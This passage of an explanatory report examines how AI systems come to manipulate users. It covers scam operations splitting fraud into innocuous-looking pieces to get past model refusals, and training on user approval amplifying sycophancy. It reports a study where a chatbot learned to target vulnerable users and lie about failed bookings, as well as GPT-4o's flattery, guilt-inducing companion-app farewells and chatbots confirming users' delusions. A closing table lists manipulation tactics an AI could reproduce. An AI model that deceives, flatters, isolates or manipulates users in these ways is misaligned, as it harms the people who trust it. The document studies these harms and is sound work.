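"Robust" also describes the models' behaviour under fairly gentle conditions. Francis and colleagues used one common setup and did not try to trick any model into ignoring its safety training, as a determined fraudster would. *I Do Intend to Deliver* mentions earlier work by Badhe, in which an agent conducted entire scam calls and got past refusals because the task was split into harmless-looking pieces. The paper also notes that models can often tell when someone is testing them. If the frontier models recognised the simulated dating site as a test, they may have behaved better there than on a real one.

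Scam compounds already divide the work into pieces. Kinetz (2026) reports in *Four days to make victims fall in love* that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who posed as "Ella", reached people in at least 17 countries with software built on American companies' models. A model has very little reason to refuse a request to translate one affectionate sentence. A test in which the AI runs the whole fraud by itself doesn't cover this kind of use.

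A syndicate also doesn't need a model that will ask for the money. EconoTimes reports that the closed frontier models generally stopped before the final request. If a model built trust for weeks and refused only that request, it would already have done the work that occupies most of a compound's staff. A person could then take over, as senior staff do now. Francis and colleagues list this mix of AI and human work among the things still to test.

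Developers of open-source models have little control over how people use them. Anthropic could ban the studio behind the dating apps once it found out what the studio was doing, but a fraudster who runs a downloaded model has no account to ban. The developer also can't add better safeguards to a copy already on someone else's computer.

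## Companion apps and assistants trained to please

A fraudster flatters people or makes them feel guilty because it brings in money. A chatbot can end up doing the same because it leads to good ratings or longer conversations, even if nobody at the company planned it.

### How training on approval can favour manipulation

A developer trains a chatbot on approval by having the model write replies to many messages and scoring each reply. The score may come from a paid rater, a user's thumbs-up or how long the user kept chatting. Training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the developer repeats the process with the updated model. A thumbs-up counts the same whether the reply was useful or merely flattering.

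Small differences in user approval can make a model much more flattering over repeated rounds of training. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its replies. Users approve of 80% of the flattering replies and 60% of the others, and the developer trains the next version to imitate only the approved replies. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 80/60, or 4/3. The share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 13% after one round, 32% after five and 66% after ten. Real training is more complicated, and developers usually score accuracy and safety too, which can limit flattery.

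Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Earlier studies found that some kinds of sycophancy grew after training on human feedback, but according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), it was often unclear whether the scores given to replies or the training algorithm was responsible. The paper traces the problem to people's comparisons of replies. If those comparisons favour agreement, the scoring system learns the same bias, and training then amplifies it.

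### A model that learned whom to exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this process could go. They had other language models play the users of a small Meta model that already had safety training, and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some simulated users wanted support with a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Others wanted to book a ticket, get advice on a risky decision or talk about politics.

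The researchers designed these users to reward certain bad replies. For example, a user tempted by drugs approved when the chatbot encouraged the habit. A user booking a flight tended to disapprove when told about an error, and could not see whether the booking had gone through. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and lying about failed bookings.

Most real people would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so in another version of the support setting only 2% of users did. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice, and it still learned to do this when no one was described as gullible. Scam compounds deliberately look for lonely and trusting people, whereas this model learned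 to single out exploitable users from the ratings alone.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change in the model trained with 2% exploitable users. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, which is harder to notice.

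When the researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so this doesn't settle whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

No real people took part, so the study can't measure how many users would reward harmful replies. The training also rewarded exchanges of only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, the training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase much. To learn to groom someone over several weeks, a model would need a training method that can connect an early kindness to a much later reward.

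### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, a similar problem appeared in a product with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By that Sunday the company could see something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update the next day.

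The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source of scores in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It has since promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

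This is a documented case of accidental reproduction, since OpenAI did not want the model to behave this way. It fits Klenk's idea of manipulation as carelessness, because staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but released the model without measuring sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

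### Replies to users who say goodbye

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep people chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

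The researchers tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a stock farewell. No real users took part in this test, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so the tactics are avoidable.

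To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built an AI companion and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards in the experiment |
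|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Implies the chatbot will suffer | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13.4% | 1.59 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The most effective tactic was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say before the user left. People who received it sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got a neutral farewell. The ratio is large partly because the second group wrote almost nothing. The difference in time was about 82 seconds.

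The hint made people curious, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even to a chatbot that had just described grabbing their arm. A company that counts messages would record all this as engagement, and if it also trained its model on that count, the model could learn to annoy people.

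The hint worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need much emotional attachment. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated the app. Pleading and restraint made them more inclined to stop using it, but the hint did not, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that watched only for lost customers might therefore remove the pleading and restraint but keep the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

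De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the tactics in these farewells came from training or from developers' instructions. On three of the apps, they chatted with popular characters picked at random, and whoever created a character may have meant it to be possessive. They found that the tactics are common in these apps, but some may be deliberate.

### Advice that takes the user's side

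A general-purpose assistant can please people less conspicuously, by telling them they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

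Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that, across all their tests, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On ordinary advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate there was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points rather than a relative increase, and would put them at about 87%. These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the results don't cover the newest models.

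The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

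In a related experiment with imagined conflicts, agreement significantly affected these judgments, but a warm, informal style did not. A friendly tone may therefore be fairly harmless if the chatbot will still disagree with the user.

Fraudsters and recruiters sometimes isolate people by turning them against friends and family. A chatbot that makes someone less willing to apologise might weaken the same relationships without anyone wanting that. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended after one conversation, not what happened to their friendships. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic.

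The word "dependence" in the paper's title is also rather strong for a stated intention to come back. People return to a good doctor too, and a companion's warmth may be what a lonely person needs. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas also worked on, provides evidence of at least a short-term benefit. Over a week, participants' loneliness fell after each daily session with a chatbot, and on four of the seven days it was significantly lower than in a comparison group.

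### What happens after a month

Two longer trials had less favourable results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

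But participants chose how long to chat, so a bad month may have led to more chatting rather than resulted from it. The researchers did randomly assign voice and topic, the subjects of the questions they registered in advance, which are listed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). For the same amount of use, people who talked to an emotionally expressive voice were less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. These results don't fit the simple claim that warmer or more intimate chatbots make people more dependent. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't establish whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

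In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to make the model more or less inclined to befriend the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to models ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. Participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

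In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Participants also became sadder about conversations ending, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Their sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm models. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, which also happens in some addictions.

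The warm models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. The trial was large enough that an average difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

The researchers also found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. That figure includes people who used the cold models, so it doesn't measure the effect of warmth. The warm models added about one such person for every 23 users, or roughly 4 percentage points. People who discussed emotional topics with a warm model had one extra case for every 11 users, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. These patterns in people's ratings don't amount to a diagnosis of addiction.

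Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, while the most intense ones put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than the level that produced the most attachment, but models had been getting warmer each year. The trial helps explain how this could happen without anyone planning it. Developers often train on ratings of single conversations, which capture warmth when it is most appealing and miss the decline that follows.

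### Telling benefit from dependence

Later work has not settled the matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion.

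*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with chatbots had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. But the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people turned to chatbots after losing friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out by the second survey, mostly because they had left the survey platform.

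The same person can both benefit from a companion app and depend on it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user who told her chatbot that it had helped keep her alive. The chatbot had also encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. Yet she felt guilty for not spending enough time with it. Counting her visits would not show whether she came back for help or out of guilt.

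Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning existing companion users to continue, cut down or stop, and following them for several months. Distress in the first few days would prove little, because people also miss things that were good for them. If the people who stopped recovered soon and saw more of their friends, the chatbot had probably been taking the place of something better. If they stayed lonelier than the people who continued, it had probably been helping. Researchers would have to look at lonely people and heavy users separately, since an average could hide harm to a few. They also could not ethically take the chatbot away from someone who believes it keeps her alive, so the trial would leave out some of the people they most need to understand.

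A company could run a gentler version by giving a random half of its users plain goodbyes. If those users spent less time in the app and were no worse off months later, the extra time had done the other users little good.

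## Chatbot users drawn into false beliefs and away from other people

Trials lasting a few weeks would probably miss the most serious cases. Some people have talked to ChatGPT for months, become convinced that they had made a great discovery or had a divine mission, and stopped seeing their families. People most often compare these cases to cults. Much of what we know about them comes from lawsuits, so it is one side's account.

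### Three lawsuits against OpenAI

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) describes the plaintiffs as survivors of delusions and families of people who died by suicide, all of whom blame the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, lists four people who died and three survivors.

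One of the dead was Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas. According to his parents' complaint, as summarised by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), he was a successful student from a loving family who began using ChatGPT for homework. They allege that over months of conversation it encouraged him to isolate himself, and that this contributed to mental illness and his suicide in July 2025. Sebastian Hills, on the site Villpress, quotes court documents in which ChatGPT told Shamblin he "didn't owe anyone" contact, even on his mother's birthday.

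Hills adds that Shamblin had never told ChatGPT about any conflict with his family. If so, ChatGPT wasn't taking his side in a quarrel, as a chatbot trained to agree might do. But he may have said only that he didn't feel like calling them, and ChatGPT may have approved. The full conversations would show which of them first suggested keeping away from his family.

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario, survived. According to his complaint, quoted in Fortune (2025), ChatGPT was a useful "resource tool" for more than two years and then began "manipulating, and inducing him to experience delusions". The complaint states that he had no earlier mental illness. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT told them they were special* reports that ChatGPT convinced him he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Jacob Irwin, another of the seven, tells a similar story about faster-than-light travel. Both men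 withdrew from relatives who tried to stop them, and they sometimes used ChatGPT for more than 14 hours a day.

Hannah Madden, a 32-year-old from North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to leave her job and isolate herself from her family, according to TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*. Ubergizmo (2025) reports that she lost money and that doctors committed her to a psychiatric hospital against her will.

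The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people dependent on it. In their petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they cite the chatbot's memory for intimate details, humanlike empathy, flattery, constant availability and tendency to prolong conversations. Eight state attorneys general made a related argument when they sued in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users.

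The same features could have caused harm without anyone planning it. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whom Ubergizmo quotes, thinks chatbots can unintentionally promote codependence because they are supportive and always available. The psychiatrist John Torous told TechCrunch that a person who talked this way would seem to be "taking advantage of someone in a weak moment", but he found it hard to understand why it was happening or how widespread it was.

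OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update in April 2025, days after releasing it, but Shamblin died in July. If his parents are right, the problem was not limited to that update.

OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the suits. It also pointed to features that detect emotional distress and refer users to human help. In February 2026 a judge grouped 12 cases against the company, including these three, and paused them until another judge could take over. OpenAI had supported the grouping. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

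### Did ChatGPT cause the harm?

Some of these people might have become ill anyway. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder, shared his delusions with ChatGPT, and claims it drove him deeper into them. This could be true, but it is hard to tell how much worse his illness would have become without a chatbot. Withdrawal from friends is also a common early sign of depression and psychosis, so in some cases the illness may have caused the isolation and the long hours of chatting.

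The order of events could help separate these explanations. Suppose two years of Brooks's messages contain nothing unusual, and then ChatGPT was the first to call his ideas a historic discovery. Illness alone would be a weaker explanation than if he had already claimed the discovery when he came to ChatGPT and asked it to confirm it.

Selection is also a problem, because lawyers choose clients with strong cases and quote the worst messages, and reporters choose the most striking of those cases. The complaints resemble each other partly because the same lawyers wrote most of them. The petition attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people it covers, including two teenagers, although this is not a standard psychiatric diagnosis. The eight state suits share long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

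We also can't infer how common the harm is from the number of lawsuits. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would surely discuss their delusions with a chatbot. A few dozen lawsuits could therefore arise by coincidence. The lawsuits could also reflect only a small fraction of the harm, because most people who are hurt never sue.

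OpenAI is in a better position to investigate. If it gives a new model or memory feature to some users before others, it could check whether signs of delusion become more common in the first group. This would show whether the change made things worse on average, though not whether it harmed a particular person.

### Spiralism

The lawsuits describe people alone with a chatbot, but some users with similar beliefs have found each other. "Spiralism" is a loose, quasi-religious set of ideas about AI consciousness, unity and endless self-reflection, with the spiral as its main symbol. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) pieced together how it spread by looking through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit.

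In Lopez's typical case, a user announces in April 2025 that a ChatGPT persona has "awakened". In May the user introduces it on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot wrote. The user posts less about older interests, and the pair call themselves a "dyad", often a romantic one. By June they have a project, such as a website, a new forum or a campaign for AI rights. Many also share short texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. By July, chatbots are writing nearly everything some accounts post. Lopez notes that the order and timing vary a good deal.

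These posts and their shared vocabulary of spirals, flames and alchemical symbols are well documented. Lopez also tried a few of the circulating texts on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. How often each stage occurs is less certain. Lopez calls the project "a very consistent development", but *Parasitic AI*, a later account by CivAI, reports it in about 30% of cases.

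Her explanation is more speculative. She thinks the persona is an agent separate from the language model running it, and that it gets users to serve its interests, including by creating more personas. She compares this to parasitism, which doesn't require intent. But she also thinks the personas really care about the spiral, partly because they write about it so much to each other. A language model continues whatever conversation it is given, so two chatbots exchanging mystical messages will probably produce more of them whether or not either cares about anything.

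A more ordinary explanation would be that people interested in mysticism share prompts, and a model trained to please them responds in kind. Lopez lists an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, along with heavy drug use and with mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury. She also found personas that opposed spiralism, and thought they were just mirroring their users. This explanation is weaker if, as she believes, GPT-4o produced these personas for people who had never seen the prompts. But it is hard to tell from a Reddit account what its owner had read beforehand.

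The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* notes that talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive, and considers what the idea predicts. It might predict that the personas best at spreading become more common even when they make their users unhappy. If users just kept the personas they enjoyed, the parasite theory would add little.

We also know little about how much harm spiralism does. Lopez stresses that psychosis is the exception and that some cases seem benign, or even seem to have prevented a suicide. She still considers most cases harmful, mainly because the chatbot reinforces false beliefs. In her replies to readers, she said she had not wanted to draw hostile attention to individuals or psychoanalyse them, which is considerate but makes her judgment hard to check. She also thought most of these users felt energised and hopeful, partly because the chatbot had inflated their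 sense of importance.

### How often Claude confirmed false beliefs

Lopez looked for unusual accounts, so she couldn't say how common they were. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed a random sample of 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them data that outsiders rarely get and a stake in the result.

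To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that Claude might distort users' beliefs about reality, that users might hand over their moral judgments to it, and that they might hand over their personal decisions to it. The researchers called these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do.

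Severe reality distortion, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The worst conversations resemble the ones in the lawsuits. In one group, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them. They asked "am I crazy?", and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". These conversations typically went on for 30 to 50 turns or more while the supposed plot grew. In another group, Claude agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. Across all the reality distortion cases, Claude mostly endorsed false beliefs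 that users already held and seldom invented them.

In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted on one, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users expressed no regret. The true rate is probably higher than 0.048%, because people don't always come back to report what they did.

The ratings are uncertain. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-point scale, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that a few such differences could change their rate considerably. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

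The study also counted conversations rather than people. The 0.076% comes to roughly 1,140 conversations, which could belong to 1,140 people or to 100 people who kept returning. The researchers could not link one person's conversations, so they could not see anyone drift away from friends over several months. The figures may not apply to ChatGPT either, since about 40% of the conversations with Claude concerned software. But at 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 daily.

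In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who rate replies may not be typical, but training a model on these ratings would still risk making the problem worse. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this set during 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models or the people giving feedback had changed.

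### The two conditions for conversion

Research on religious conversion best supports two conditions for it, emotional bonds and intensive interaction, and a chatbot can provide both. Brooks and Irwin sometimes spent 14 hours a day with ChatGPT. Few of the first Unification Church converts in California can have spent that long with other members, because most of them kept their jobs.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, those in which the user was more attached to Claude more often showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief or done something out of character. Seeing Claude as an authority had a similarly strong association with these outcomes. The evidence that attachment matters is limited, though, because the same model rated both the attachment and the outcome from the same transcript. People who confide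 their love for a chatbot may also be more likely to tell it what they did next.

The belief usually starts with the chatbot user, whereas Lofland and Stark's converts to a religious group took on beliefs that their new friends already held. Claude had no such message to pass on. Most often, users brought their own suspicions, asked Claude to agree and built on its answer. A chatbot user may therefore end up with a theory that nobody else holds.

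These cases also usually have no leader, no settled doctrine and nobody collecting money or labour. OpenAI may earn a subscription fee from a user like Brooks, but it gains nothing from his belief in a mathematical discovery. A chatbot can't forbid anyone to see their family, and leaving it doesn't mean losing a home, as leaving the church did for many members. So these cases don't fit the definition of a high-control group. Leaving can still be hard for someone who has given up a job and stopped speaking to relatives, as Madden says she did.

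Spiralism comes closer to a religious movement. It has symbols, forums where believers encourage one another, and members who work hard to spread the message. But Lopez could not tell how much they share an ideology and how much they just like the same themes. Their work doesn't appear to enrich anyone.

### A "cult of one"

In Psychiatric Times' *Cultish*, an interview about her book of that name, the writer Amanda Montell calls a toxic relationship "a cult of 1". She was talking about abusive partners, who she found use much the same techniques as cult leaders, such as love bombing, setting "us" against "them", and gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions). This description fits Jean Booth's "Donnie" well.

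The comparison with chatbots is useful only because it shows that a person can become isolated and dependent without joining anything. It is otherwise rather loose. The abuser Montell describes obscures the truth to gain and keep power, and there is no good evidence that ChatGPT or Claude was after power over these users. The chatbots also didn't rely mainly on gaslighting. Donnie made Booth distrust her own sound judgment, while Claude told people who wondered whether they were crazy that their beliefs were right.

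It is also unclear whether the chatbot or the user would be the leader. An abusive partner leads the victim, and some users did treat Claude as a master whose permission they needed. But when Claude agreed that a user was a prophet, the user had the revelations and Claude was more like a disciple. Some users required Claude to call them "Master", though part of this was probably role-play.

This difference affects what a worried family can do. Booth's friends could at least look for proof that Donnie was not who he claimed to be. Brooks already knew he was talking to a chatbot, so his relatives had to persuade him that his own discovery was wrong.

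## Which tactics the cases share and which an AI can reproduce

In 2017, social work researchers at Rutgers University directly compared fraud and cult recruitment, along with human trafficking, gangs and domestic abuse. New Jersey lawmakers had ordered a study of "predatory alienation" after a campaign by NJ Safe & Sound, a non-profit whose founders had personal experience of it.

The New Jersey Legislature's *Bill Text* (2017) defines predatory alienation as one person's "extreme undue influence on, or coercive persuasion or psychologically damaging manipulation of" another. The conduct must result in physical or emotional harm, lost money, a disrupted parent-child relationship, a deceptive or exploitative relationship, or isolation from family and friends.

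Lawmakers wrote this definition only for the study, and it would be hard to enforce because the act doesn't specify when influence becomes "undue". It also covers only what a person does, so a chatbot that cut someone off from their family would fall outside it unless a court treated the company as the person responsible. BillTrack50's *A3627* (2024) summarises a later bill, which died in January 2026, that covered groups as well as individuals but required the manipulator to seek "sweeping control" over the victim. This requirement would exclude accidental harm by a chatbot, and perhaps a romance fraudster who only wants money.

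### The Rutgers comparison

Cronin, Hodge and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the State of Predatory Alienation in New Jersey*, reviewed published research and then interviewed 22 people chosen for their professional work with victims, for about an hour each. Nine worked in law enforcement or law, and the other 13 were service providers, including advocates and expert consultants. Only two of the 22 specialised in cults.

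Cronin and colleagues sorted the tactics into grooming, isolation, abuse or threats, and high pressure. Grooming includes love bombing, gifts, acting as a replacement family and gradually increasing what the victim has to put up with. Isolation can mean taking away the victim's phone or taking up all their time. Threats range from violence to ending the relationship. High-pressure tactics, such as false deadlines and repeated calls, are more typical of quick telephone scams. The researchers also found that isolation usually begins while grooming is still under way.

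These findings closely match the research on romance fraud and the Unification Church, but they don't independently confirm it. Cronin and colleagues took much of their romance fraud material from Whitty and much of their cult material from Margaret Singer. Where they cite either, they repeat a claim without testing it. They also describe the victims Whitty studied as older adults, although her interviewees were as young as 38.

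The interviews are better evidence, but they aren't fully independent either. Several of the professionals mentioned "love bombing" and one mentioned the "foot in the door technique", so they had probably learned some of the same theory. The interviewers also asked how cults and con artists use predatory alienation, which assumed that both groups do.

The study's design made similarities easy to find, because the researchers searched for work on grooming and isolation and so were bound to find both. They didn't compare these cases with ordinary friendships, churches or sales jobs, so they couldn't show which tactics are unique to abuse.

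### Eleven tactics

The table below draws mainly on the separate studies of fraud, recruitment and AI. Its last column is a judgment about how an AI system could come to use each tactic. "By accident" means nobody asked for the tactic, and "on purpose" means someone would probably have to instruct the system or give it a goal.

| Tactic | Where it appears | What it requires | How an AI could come to use it |
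|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and attentive listening | Fraud and recruitment | Replies that fit what the person has said | By accident |
| Daily contact | Fraud and recruitment | Constant availability, and someone to start each conversation | By accident, if the user starts |
| Drawing out secrets | Fraud and recruitment | Patience and an impression of privacy | By accident |
| Discrediting outsiders | Fraud and recruitment | A grievance or worry to build on | By accident |
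| Explaining away doubt | Fraud and recruitment | A plausible answer to each objection | By accident |
| A tailored persona | Mainly fraud, sometimes recruitment | A false identity that suits the target | On purpose |
| Small requests before large ones | Fraud and recruitment | A goal, and a record of what the person has agreed to | On purpose |
| Invented crises | Fraud | A false story and a way to collect money | On purpose |
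| Threats to withdraw | Fraud and recruitment | A relationship the person is afraid to lose | On purpose |
| Group pressure | Recruitment | Several people who seem to agree | Text alone can only imitate it |
| Control of sleep, money or housing | Recruitment | Practical power over someone's daily life | Text alone cannot supply it |

Praise is the clearest example of a tactic an AI can reproduce, because OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users even though the company didn't intend it to. An assistant can also accidentally explain away users' doubts, as Claude did when some users wondered whether they were crazy. Members of the Unification Church suppressed their own doubts more deliberately. The New York Review of Books describes one who had "Smash Out Doubt" written on his knuckles in indelible ink.

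Chatbots discredit outsiders a little differently from cult recruiters. One of the Rutgers interviewees, a specialist in cults, described recruiters asking a student why their parents hadn't sent them to a better college, and suggesting that the parents didn't want them to succeed. The recruiter supplies the grievance in that case, whereas a chatbot user more often brings one and the chatbot takes the user's side, as the models Cheng and colleagues tested often did.

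### The difficult placements

Daily contact arguably fits under either heading. A language model doesn't write to anyone until something prompts it. For their texting experiment, Gressel and colleagues had to build separate software that restarted the conversation after a long silence, unless the participant had already said goodnight. A company would have to choose to add similar software to a chatbot. But people can talk to a chatbot all day without it, as Allan Brooks sometimes did, and the contact was just as intensive even though he started it.

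Users also confide in chatbots without much encouragement, so an assistant can draw out secrets by accident, but it doesn't necessarily exploit them later. A worker from a scam compound told Gressel and colleagues about training in how to give targets "emotional value", and mentioned a personality test as part of it. If a user is afraid of being alone, an assistant might remember this and mention it to comfort her, while a fraudster could use it to choose when to threaten to leave.

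A tailored persona belongs under "on purpose" because fraud usually depends on a false human identity, with a job and a family to match, and an assistant is much less likely to keep that up for weeks unless someone asks it to. Asking is easy, since one sentence of instructions was enough to make the models in the texting experiment hide that they were AI. Lopez believed that some of the ChatGPT personas she collected had appeared without any prompting, which seems to count against this placement, but those personas presented themselves as awakened AIs, not as humans.

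The tactic of making small requests before large ones is harder to classify. Conversations can escalate by accident, as they did when Claude helped users add detail to imagined plots against them. But Claude wasn't leading those users towards a particular request, whereas each longer stay at the Boonville camp brought recruits closer to joining.

This placement is probably the most likely to change. Williams and colleagues had trouble training a model on longer exchanges. But if a company found a way to do it and rewarded its model whenever a user was still paying six months later, the model might, without being told to, learn to move users toward a bigger subscription in small steps.

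It is also uncertain whether an AI would reproduce threats to withdraw. A fraudster threatens to end the relationship to get something, usually money, whereas the guilt a companion app causes in a departing user may well be accidental. Training on users' approval should make such threats less likely, because people would probably dislike them as much as the pleading that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

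Someone who runs enough accounts can imitate group pressure through text. The studio behind the fake dating apps created thousands of invented admirers for its users, and a fraudster could have a few personas agree with each other about an investment. But reading their messages still wouldn't be much like spending whole days among members at Boonville.

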